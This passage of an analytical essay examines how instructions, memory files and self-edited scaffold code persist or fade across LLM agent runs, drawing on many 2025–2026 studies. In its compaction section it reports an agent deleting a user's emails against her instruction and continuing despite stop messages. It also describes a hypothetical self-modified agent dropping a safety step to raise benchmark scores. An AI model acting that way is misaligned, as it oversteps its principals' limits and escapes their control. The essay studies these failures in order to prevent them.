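LLaMA2 is an old model, but newer ones show fading too. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 12 models through a simulated debugging session. At turn 2 the model reads a file with eight rules. Three are requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five are bans, such as never using bullet points. The script then keeps asking the model to continue its investigation. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25 it asks for a long report on the incident, and a program checks the report against all eight rules. There were usually 30 trials for each model and turn. Gamage has results for individual rules from four of the models:

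| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Incident number: turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 37% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first three models, bans failed significantly more often than requirements. Across 363 trials, some with extra material in the context, Gemma used bullet points in only 2, so fading does not necessarily occur in every model.

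Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements hold is broader than the results support. The ban on bullet points accounts for most of the decay. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, from 100 to 53 per cent, but compliance with bans on the first person and on the word "however" stayed at 90 per cent or more in all four models. Qwen met one requirement, to end every response with an audit mark, less than half the time at every depth.

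The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Gamage favours a loss of attention to the rules, but could not measure it because most commercial providers do not reveal attention weights. The model may instead be copying its own earlier responses. Each response that contains the incident number gives it another example to follow, whereas a response without bullet points leaves nothing visible to copy, and a single slip adds an example of using them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If copying is the main cause, the incident number persists because earlier responses contain it, and the ban on bullet points fails partly because of earlier slips.

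Tokens may be a better unit than turns for measuring time, because when Gamage included both in the analysis, only the number of tokens in the context predicted failures. But the kind of text also matters. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 73 to 50 per cent, and Qwen's from 60 to 10. In two other models, Gamage also tried neutral descriptions of similar length, which had much less effect or none.

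Mistral's compliance with the ban drops below half at about turn 11. If we take 11 turns as the ban's rough lifetime, R is about 11 for a single turn and 0.4 for a 25-turn session. The ban is then a weak constraint on each early turn and no constraint on the session as a whole, even though its text remains intact throughout.

### Other measurements of fading

Agents can also become less likely to follow a requirement as a run goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, added a rule to the file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads at the start of each session, telling it to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, none of 1,669 functions contained the comment, so any compliance was due to the rule. Over 1,650 sessions, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6 per cent with each further function the agent wrote in a session.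 At that rate, compliance that began at 95 per cent would fall to about 89 per cent by the sixteenth function. The actual decline was less regular. Much of it came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan had not set out to look for the decline and found it during the analysis. Neither the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the rule in it had a detectable effect.

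Conversations show larger declines. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, collected 1,446 instructions from real users, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. They call every such instruction a constraint, whether or not it would meet the two conditions. Average accuracy fell by 26 per cent between the first and last turns with one instruction given at the start, by 38 per cent with three given together, and by 63 per cent with three added one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had its accuracy fall by up to 12 per cent with a single instruction. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the program dropped the oldest turns, which may sometimes have included the instruction.

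Their most useful result for the two readings comes from conversations in which a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns. After each replacement, accuracy returned to about its starting level, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than at first. A long context therefore weakens the effect of older instructions without making the model unable to follow new ones.

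The decline may also stop before the effect is gone. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far the token probabilities of three open models were from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. Call this distance D. They fitted its change from one turn to the next as

ΔD = *a* + *b*D

and found *b* to be negative. D then tends to rise when it is low and fall when it is high, and settles at −*a*/*b*. For the smallest Llama model they tested, this level was 20.4. If that is typical, an instruction could meet condition I, weakly, for the whole of a run. But the tests lasted only about ten turns. Random fluctuation alone would also produce a negative *b*, since an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. The 50-turn results are better evidence about long runs, and they show accuracy still falling.

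Despite its title, *Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measures the effect of having more rules to follow at once, not the effect of time. It compares programming tasks with few and many structural requirements, such as a particular database or architecture, and finds that capable agents lose 30 points on average between the least and most specified tasks. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) lists the number of instructions and the course of a dialogue as separate causes of failure, and the figures from Canaverde and colleagues suggest that each makes the other worse.

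### Which condition gives way?

An instruction's share of influence can shrink as the context grows, even though the instruction itself stays the same, much as a boulder diverts a smaller share of a stream when the water rises. Later tokens cannot change the instruction's keys and values. But its share of influence also depends on the rest of the context and the queries of new tokens, which do change during a run.

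This favours the reading on which condition I weakens, but not decisively, because Montévil and Mossio also identify a vascular system partly by a relation, what it does for the cells. Someone who defines an instruction by its share of attention can consistently say that condition II fails. On either reading, the instruction is no longer a constraint once its effect has gone, but the two readings call for different measurements. Testing condition I means comparing what the model does with and without the instruction, which is possible with any model. Measuring the share of attention requires access to the model's internals and a good reason to think that attention is the right measure of influence.

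Suppose an agent is told to reply in French and does so for twenty turns. If someone then deletes the instruction, the model may well continue in French because its earlier replies are still in the context. In that case, the instruction would fail condition I for the next token step but pass it for the whole run, which would never have been in French without it. Part of the instruction's effect now comes through the replies already in the context. A test of whether an instruction's effect fades should therefore name the process and state whether the earlier replies stay in the context when the instruction is removed.

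### Compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her home computer. According to her posts, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It started deleting emails. Yue sent it several messages telling it to stop and, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune*, ended up running to the computer.

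Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue herself proposed the explanation, and she did not think it complete. Before the incident she had removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed some. A lost instruction also would not explain why the agent continued after receiving new messages telling it to stop.

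An experiment supports the main part of her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox and a similar instruction. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails without permission in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it did so in 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent).

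When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One likely reason is that the summary remained in the context. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which shows that compaction can replace one constraint with another.

This is a clearer failure than fading. The instruction's words are gone, so condition II fails for any process that continues past the compaction, though it may still hold if the summary gives the same instruction in other words. Summaries often leave such instructions out. In further tests by Wang and colleagues, various methods of compaction preserved on average 17 per cent of the instructions that the researchers had inserted into contexts of 100,000 tokens. In one set of 10,000-token contexts,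 about 90 per cent survived. The summaries were about as long in both cases, so the longer contexts had to lose more.

Salle and colleagues found the same problem with stronger models. In one of their tasks, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original's code. The rules appear only in the user's first message. After the first compaction, the summary was missing about one of the three on average, and after the tenth about two. If each compaction had dropped a third of the remaining rules at random, fewer than 2 per cent would have been left after ten, rather than about a third. A rule that gets into the first summary seems to have a good chance of getting into the later ones.

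Such losses are easy to miss because the agent may do its main task as well as before. When the researchers forced compaction at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in two models that accept up to a million, the scores hardly changed. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but rules about how to work usually aren't in any file. In records of real sessions with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

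The scaffold can prevent some of this. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word and adds the summary and the agent's latest action after it. Compaction then leaves rules in the task prompt intact, but an instruction the user adds later survives only if the summary includes it. Wang and colleagues added a separate step that extracts the user's instructions and attaches them to each summary, which preserved over 90 per cent of the instructions.

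### What repetition does

Protecting the text from compaction does not stop its effect from fading. The scaffold sends the system prompt with every call, but always at the beginning of the context, so the only copy gets further from the newest token as the run continues. To counter the fading, the scaffold has to add a new copy near the end.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who talks to a friend about school. The student's symptoms usually became less noticeable over time. In some conversations, the scaffold inserted the full description of the student again after turns 8, 16 and 24, and in others it inserted a two-sentence reminder. Each insertion stayed in the context for only one reply. The full description reduced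 the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and the short reminder by 22 to 27 per cent. These ranges include versions in which the scaffold waited until it detected drift, which worked no better than a fixed schedule. Drift fell by 87 per cent when another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the starting point and wrote a specific correction. None of the methods stopped drift altogether.

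Reminders also helped in tests by Dongre and colleagues, lowering the level at which the Llama model settled from 20.4 to 17.6. Gamage recommends repeating bans at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. These intervals are a reasonable guess from the rate of decay, but Gamage's experiment did not test repeating the rules.

Repeating an instruction changes what kind of constraint it is. A single copy at the start of the context is like the trellis, which somebody made once and which then has to last. An instruction that the scaffold repeats is more like a cell's enzymes, where each copy matters for a short time and the effect lasts because new copies keep coming. In the theory's terms this is fast dependence, because each insertion takes far less time than the run the instruction has to guide. Like any repair, the repetition works only if it happens often enough.

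Wang and colleagues also studied records of coding agents working under instructions from real bug reports. Some agents restated an instruction in their own messages as they worked, which gave it another chance of surviving compaction. The wording can change a little each time an agent does this. A scaffold can avoid the problem by inserting exact copies of an original, but if the agent can edit the file that holds the original, the scaffold will repeat the edited version.

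## Are memory stores and self-edited code constraints, products, or both?

A run's context ends with the run, but the files the run leaves behind can affect later runs. When the shop's agent saves a note of where the code calculates the delivery charge, the note is a product of that run. When the scaffold copies the note into a new context the next week, it becomes a candidate constraint. Code that an agent writes for its own use is likewise both a product and a candidate constraint. An enzyme also has both roles, which the theory allows as long as the enzyme stays the same while it works. Notes and code meet this condition less reliably, because an agent may rewrite them while the same run or another one still relies on them.

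### Adding an entry and rewriting the store

*LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents with very long contexts, describes memory tools that let a model create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. In many systems, a model also consolidates memory by reading a batch of old entries and writing fewer, more general ones, which often replace the originals.

Reading a memory store does not change it, but an entry can affect only the runs that read it. In those runs the effect can be large. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one memory while keeping its position and the surrounding text the same. On questions that needed the memory, removing it raised the failure rate of three models by 93 to almost 100 percentage points, and replacing it with a distorted version raised the rate by 84 to 93 points.

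Memories also affect actions that they are irrelevant to. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the tool calls that models make with no stored memories, neutral memories and biased memories. The biased memories made every model's calls much worse, although each memory stated the personal context it came from, which was enough information for the model to disregard it. A memory can therefore easily meet Condition I once a run has read it.

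Condition II depends on how the store changes. Adding an entry leaves the others word for word as they were, and so does deleting one. Rewriting the whole store puts every entry at risk each time. Suppose an agent adds one entry per run, and after every *k* runs a model rewrites the store and keeps each entry with probability *q*. Like the rule about customer records, an entry then survives for about 1/(1 − *q*) rewritings. These come *k* runs apart, so R for a single run is about

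R = *k* / (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.95 and a rewriting after every run, R is 20. The expression for R also gives the number of entries at which the store stops growing. At that point, the store holds *N* entries just before each rewriting. The rewriting keeps *qN* of them, and the agent adds *k* more before the next one, so *N* = *qN* + *k*, or *N* = *k*/(1 − *q*). With the same *q*, an agent that rewrites the store after every run would never have more than about 20 entries, however long it worked. An agent that only added entries would lose none, but its store would eventually grow too large to read in one run.

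### OpenLife's files and how often they change

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) describes six agents that ran for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, which keep nothing between sessions, so all continuity had to come from files. The researchers did not assign them tasks. Each agent had a budget, every call to its model cost money, and running out counted as death.

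In OpenLife, an agent's memory has three layers. The lowest is a graph of short propositions joined by links such as "causes" or "comes before". A model sets the strength of each link based on the meaning of the two propositions. Background processes search the graph for actions and their outcomes, and for recurring causal patterns. They condense these into the top layer, a few short files. POLICY describes how to act, while SOUL and IDENTITY describe who the agent is supposed to be. OpenLife inserts these files into the context each time the agent wakes.

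The background processes run even while the agent is at rest. In one, a model assesses recent actions by their outcomes. Another revises POLICY but adopts only changes that recur across several episodes, so POLICY should change more slowly than the sessions it draws on. A third proposes edits to SOUL and IDENTITY. The system also keeps adding to, reweighting and pruning the graph. After about ten weeks, the main connected part of one agent's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links, an average gain of 38 nodes a day, or less than one per half-hour. Masumori and colleagues do not give a rate for pruning or reweighting, so we cannot calculate R for a typical proposition.

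The data for the files are better, because that agent, called sami, also publishes posts about them. The posts are a language model's descriptions of its own files, so they are weaker evidence than logs, but they include intervals that the research paper omits. At first OpenLife woke the agent every five minutes, and sami openlife reports in *Week 1* (2026) that 85 per cent of the budget went on waking, finding nothing to do and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. Other posts mention a cycle of two hours on the third day and half an hour by the ninth.

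In the table, the process is a half-hour session. The intervals come from different dates, and the system was changing, so the ratios are rough.

| Part of sami's memory | How long it stays the same or in use | R for a half-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL, the self-description | Proposed edits every few weeks (taken as three) | at least 1,000 |
| Long-term notes | Additions once a day, at about 3 a.m. | at least 48 |
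| A diary entry | Part of the start-up reading for about 36 hours | 72 |
| Working file, with current plans | One session | about 1 |

The figure for SOUL is a minimum because the agent accepts, rejects or defers each proposal, according to samiopenlife's *the update loop is not a summary*. The figure for the long-term notes is also a minimum. Sami openlife's *I Built a Memory System for Myself* (2026) describes a nightly program that appends new lessons without changing the older ones.

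A diary entry can last without continuing to have an effect. *What Persists When You Forget Everything*, another of the agent's posts, describes diary entries as fixed once written. But according to sami openlife's *How I Rebuild My Identity Every 2 Hours* (2026), the start-up reading on the third day included only the diaries for that day and the day before. An entry written at a random time of day would therefore stay in the start-up reading for 36 hours on average. After that, it would still exist but fail condition I for most sessions. By the ninth day, the agent had stopped reading the full diary at start-up.

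### When an R of 1 is enough, and when it fails

The working file has the lowest ratio in the table, but the arrangement can work with an R of about 1. The agent reads the file at the start of a session and rewrites it at the end, always after the session has stopped needing the old version. The 90-day password works for the same reason.

This depends on nothing else writing to the file. In the first week, a background process also had permission to update it. *My Memory Daemon Ate My Intentions*, also by the agent, describes how the process replaced the list of plans with a summary of recent activity. The process ran between sessions, so the file didn't change during any session. But a plan has to last from the session that makes it to the session that carries it out, and these plans were gone before the second session started. *My Memory Architecture* reports that the fix was to let only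 the agent write to the file.

Sessions can also interfere with one another. One morning the agent published essay 432 twice, with different titles and texts. According to samiopenlife's *Essay 432 Was Written Twice*, a session that ends before fully updating the working file leaves an incomplete record, and here two sessions each filled the same gap without a record of the other. The file had failed to change in time for the next sessions, so a longer-lasting text would not have helped.

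A second kind of note lasts even less time. Near the end of a session, the agent writes a handoff file that lists what it has finished, what to do next and what to watch out for. The next session reads the file and deletes it, but the text stays in the context and can guide the rest of the session. For condition II, the copy in the context is what matters, as with the scaffold that copies a rule at the start of a run and ignores later edits to the original.

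### What changed around the files

People did much of the maintenance in OpenLife. Masumori and colleagues created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, and made changes the agents requested. A seventh agent applied changes to code and settings under human supervision. The researchers also added processes, sensors and tools during the deployment. They regard this as part of the method because they wanted to study a system that could alter its own surroundings.

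The graphs of the results mark four major changes to the architecture over the twelve-week deployment, or one every three weeks on average. The architecture's R is therefore about 1,000 for a half-hour session and 0.25 for the whole deployment. Nearly every session ran under a single architecture, but the deployment spanned several, which limits what one can conclude from trends over the twelve weeks.

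The clearest trend is that the agents came to act unprompted more often. Masumori and colleagues count a message on the chat service Discord as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Early on, nearly all the messages were replies. In late April the researchers removed a passage from the system prompt that called the agent an assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. They described the agent as artificial life instead, and the share of spontaneous messages then rose steeply. In *Week 1*, the agent dates a similar rewriting to its fifth day, at the end of March, so the prompt may have changed more than once. The removed passage was probably a strong constraint on the earlier sessions, but the researchers made other changes around the same time and say they cannot separate the effects.

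They also measured how different the agents became from one another. They turned each agent's unprompted output into lists of numbers that represent its content, and computed how well these separated the six agents. The separation was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then stayed well above its starting level. In Discord conversations it remained near zero throughout. Differences in the agents' memories could explain the separation in unprompted output, as could differences between the models they ran on. Two of the six, sami and uro, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing just those two would have better tested what the files contribute, but the paper gives only a score for the whole group.

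No agent earned enough to cover its own costs. Each began with $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave each one $15 a day. Around day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays, the first money any agent had earned outside an assigned task.

### Context collapse

OpenLife was not a controlled experiment, and its agents' accounts of lost plans are anecdotes. More systematic evidence about rewriting comes from tests in which an agent solves a series of problems and updates its memory after each one.

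In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its entire collection of lessons at every step. They used AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the collection was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step, the model cut the collection to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the agent scored without any collection. They call this context collapse.

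The formula for R assumed that entries disappear independently, a few at a time, but in a collapse nearly all of them disappear at once. If lessons lasted about 60 steps on average, R for one step would be about 60, a fairly safe-looking value, whether the store lost one lesson in sixty at each step or kept them all and then lost them together. Losing them together is worse for any instruction that has a backup elsewhere in the store, because the backup is lost too. The published figures describe a single collapse, so we cannot tell from them how often such collapses happen.

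Their own method avoids complete rewrites by storing lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. After each task, a model proposes a few new items, and ordinary code, which cannot paraphrase, merges them into the store. A further step removes near-duplicates. On average, the method outperformed other methods by 10.6 per cent on agent tasks and 8.6 per cent on financial ones.

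### Slow drift, and what causes it

Smaller errors can also build up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which repeated summaries gradually turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent does something the user would not want. *Memory Is a Derivation* measured two such changes in memories written by models. As the models repeatedly extracted and consolidated these memories, the stated times of events shifted, and plans turned into accomplished facts. In one case, a person's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The entry survived each round, so counting entries would not have revealed the loss. But answering a question about what she had done so far would require knowing that the academy was only a plan.

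The most detailed tests are by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions together, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds. Across ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5 per cent without memory to 38.5 per cent after ten rounds.

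Stronger models also decline, though they may improve first. The researchers also gave a coding agent full control over its own memory, including what to revise or delete. With Claude Sonnet 5, accuracy rose from 40 to 58 per cent and then fell to 48 by step 400. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 78 to 80 and then fell to 68, so by the end the model would have done better with no memory.

To find out which part of the updating was responsible, they gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles under five sets of rules:

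| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| No lessons; keep the original solutions | 76.6% |

The table only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points when the model could see its earlier lessons but not delete them, and hiding those lessons gained another 20. A likely reason is that earlier lessons influence how the model writes later ones, so an early mistake gets into later lessons even when the model rewrites nothing.

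The second and third rows also show that lasting longer does not necessarily make a lesson useful. In an add-only store, every lesson stays as written, so its R keeps growing, yet accuracy was 14 points higher when the model could delete lessons. A wrong lesson that lasts for 400 steps meets both conditions, so it is a constraint, but a harmful one. A memory's usefulness therefore depends on the content of its entries as well as how long they last.

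Keeping the original records did best in this test and often in others. On household tasks in a simulated home, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time with no memory, 58 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 79 with the itemised method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, and 90 with the raw records of earlier attempts. The itemised method did better in a few other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that raw records are not a complete solution, because they grow without limit. They recommend keeping the records and consolidating only occasionally, so that the originals remain available if a summary is wrong.

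*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) proposes a similar division for a different purpose. It stores the lessons produced by consolidation in a separate file with its own address, so updating them does not alter the certificate that identifies the agent. The certificate therefore changes on a slower time scale than the lessons. The agent's behavior can still change, because the lessons enter the context and affect what it does.

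### Agents that write their successors

A scaffold is code, so a language model that can edit code can edit its own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. It starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from its archive and gives it the logs of its own test results. The agent proposes and implements an improvement to its own code, producing a new agent. The system tests the new agent on up to 200 programming problems, beginning with 10. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive and keeps its parent there too.

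After 80 iterations the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in the researchers' sample from the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying models did not change, so the gains came from the scaffold. Among other things, the agents became able to replace a few words in a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. When the researchers later tested the original scaffold and the best one with the same newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19 per cent and the best scored 59.5 per cent. That difference is strong evidence that a scaffold meets condition I.

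It also meets condition II, because the new code goes into a new agent and the parent stays unchanged in the archive. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks with two iterations running at a time, or roughly 8.4 hours per iteration. An agent from the start of the run would have an R of about 40 if the archive were deleted on the last day, and R could be far higher if the archive is kept. The phrase "self-modifying" is a little misleading, because each version writes a successor and does not change while it is at work.

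The archive also limits the damage from bad edits. In a comparison where the system kept only the latest working agent, one poor change made later improvements harder, and the results were worse. With the archive, the system could go back to any earlier version and build on it, even if that version had scored lower than its parent. The best agent descended from two such versions.

The researchers wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not edit them. The agents also could not edit the program that analysed test results and produced the instruction for each improvement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that program editable in *Hyperagents*. Their agents contain both the code that solves tasks and the code that improves agents, so a successor may have a different way of making successors. Agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing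 rewards for robots were still good at producing improved agents for a new task, grading mathematical solutions. Nearly all of this benefit came from the code that improves agents. The agents had acquired features such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance.

This moves the boundary between what stays fixed and what changes, but does not remove it. The improving code is fixed while it writes the next version. The testing method was fixed for the whole run, as were the rules for choosing parents in the main experiments. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, changes those rules in a different way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants, while the original system relied mainly on the agent's own score.

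### Agents that edit their tools in the middle of a task

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) skips the separate improvement phase. Its agent starts with only a command line, and after every step it gets a short message prompting it to consider whether a new or revised tool would help. A tool is a script that the agent saves to a file and can then run. Some tools are general, such as a search program that ignores irrelevant folders and shows only the first 20 matches, while others suit a single problem, such as one that makes library catalogue files readable. In one set of tests, the agent made about 3.3 tools per task, with a limit of 250 steps per task.

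With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 77.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.2 per cent for the same model and basic scaffold without tool-making. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, it solved 45.8 per cent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 43.6 per cent for a hand-written scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines. On a sample of 50 problems, allowing tool-making raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 62 to 76 per cent but lowered the much weaker GPT-5-Nano's from 44 to 14 per cent, because GPT-5-Nano often got stuck in a loop.

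Xia and colleagues also compare the live agent with systems that evolve in advance. On 60 problems it scored 65 per cent, against 53.3 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. They took the older systems' scores from previous work, so differences between the underlying models may account for part of the gap. The difference in preparation is easier to interpret. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 1,231 hours to evolve, and one run cost about $22,000. The Huxley-Gödel Machine needed 512 hours, while the live agent needed no preparation.

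Suppose the shop's agent worked this way on a 90-step task. It writes a search script at step 30 and changes it at step 50 to skip old files. The computer reloads the script from its file each time the agent uses it, so the change takes effect at the next search. The first version lasts 20 steps and the second lasts 40. Their R values are 20 and 40 for a single step, but 0.22 and 0.44 for the whole task, so neither version is a constraint on the task. If the second delivery charge is in an old file, a search for "delivery" finds it before step 50 but misses it afterwards. The context may then contain both results with nothing to explain why they differ.

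However, the loop that calls the model and runs the tools does not change, so it is a constraint throughout the task. Because the loop stays intact, the agent can go back to the command line and repair a new tool if it is broken. Xia and colleagues suggest that later versions could edit the loop too. An earlier system, Gödel Agent, already goes further in this direction. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, it modifies itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it runs. A bad edit could then disable the code needed to undo it.

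### What versioning can and cannot keep apart

Whether self-edited code is a constraint therefore depends on when an edit takes effect. If it takes effect in a new version, each version stays the same while it runs, and frequent edits don't lower R for any single run. If it takes effect immediately, the edited part is a constraint only on the steps between edits, so more frequent edits directly lower R.

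A live agent could get some of the benefits of versioning without the weeks of preparation by saving each revision of a tool under a new name and recording which one produced each result. The shop's agent could then see that its two searches had used different scripts. The scaffold would also have to avoid changing versions during a run, for the same reason that it has to request the same model checkpoint at every call.

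Treating each version separately helps less over a long series. Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is fixed, but the line of descent changes at every generation, and only what each successor inherits can constrain the whole line. Suppose the first version's code makes it ask before deleting customer records. If a successor drops that step and solves more programming problems, it will score higher on the tests used for selection. Nothing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests that this happened, and the researchers found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that changes selected only for benchmark scores could introduce unintended behaviour. To keep the rule for the whole line, the designers would have to put it in a part that the agents cannot edit, or test every new version for it.

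The same approach could work for memory. A scaffold could write each consolidation to a new file, test whether an agent with that file still solves old problems and follows old instructions, and keep using the previous file until the new one passes. In the AppWorld case, a test comparing the two collections would probably have rejected the 122-token version, and the agent could have kept using the earlier 18,282-token version.

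## Can one inference run act as a constraint on others?

An inference run looks clearly like a process, since it takes in a request and some context, produces edits, a report and perhaps a note for later runs, and then ends. An active thing can also act as a constraint, as a heart does when the arrangement of its valves constrains the flow of blood. A long run that directs many shorter ones might likewise constrain them through some feature that stays the same while they work.

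### A coordinator and its workers

Anthropic's Claude Science, a workbench for researchers released in mid-2026, contains runs of this kind. Quartz (2026) describes a primary agent that oversees the project and either starts specialised sub-agents or passes tasks to agents that the researchers have built. Another agent checks citations and calculations before the results go to the user. R&D World adds that a lab's data can stay on its own computers, and that Claude receives only the context needed for each step of an analysis.

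A coordinating run can be long. Anthropic used Claude Science to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, in one version of the project Claude had a 48-hour session and up to 12,500 hours of processor time, enough to keep about 260 processors running throughout. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design and folding models, and screened the results. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports minimal human involvement after the initial prompt, which was roughly 16,000 words long according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The eWeek article also describes a separate trial in which Claude analysed two sets of laboratory files in 23 and 19 minutes. A 48-hour coordinator would last about 125 times as long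 as a worker with a 23-minute task.

A ratio of 125 would be comfortable for condition II, but condition I is less certain. Suppose the shop's owner wants to check the delivery charges for 80 products. A coordinating run keeps a plan and starts one worker after another. Each worker receives a written instruction, spends six minutes on one product, and sends back a short report. If the coordinator crashes a minute after starting a worker, the worker carries on as before, because the instruction is already in its context. For those last five minutes the instruction constrains the worker and the coordinator does not, much as the trellis guides the pear tree after the blacksmith has gone home. (A coordinator that sent messages to its workers while they worked could make a difference throughout.)

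The coordinator matters more to the series of 80 products, since it decides which product comes next and how to respond to a surprising report. But it also changes over those eight hours, as its context grows and it revises its plan. Like the match in dry grass, it may seem to have no time scale at which it both makes a difference and stays the same.

However, the relevant τ, as with the river, is the time one item takes to pass through. Here a product takes about six minutes to go from the to-do list, through a worker, to a result. If the coordinator revises its plan every two hours, R is about 20. Between revisions, the plan affects where each product goes but does not itself change. The plan can therefore be a constraint on the flow of tasks, even if the coordinator as a whole is not.

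### Groups of hundreds and thousands

Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports on a project with far more agents, in which about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher whose Copenhagen colleagues had unpublished work on the same system, thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether any run directed the others. The agents could have taken their tasks from one coordinator, from a shared list, or from prompts that people wrote for them.

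More is known about the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. About 10,000 agents at a time worked in the successful group, which found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages. If that group sent nearly all of them, each agent sent one about every 20 minutes on average.

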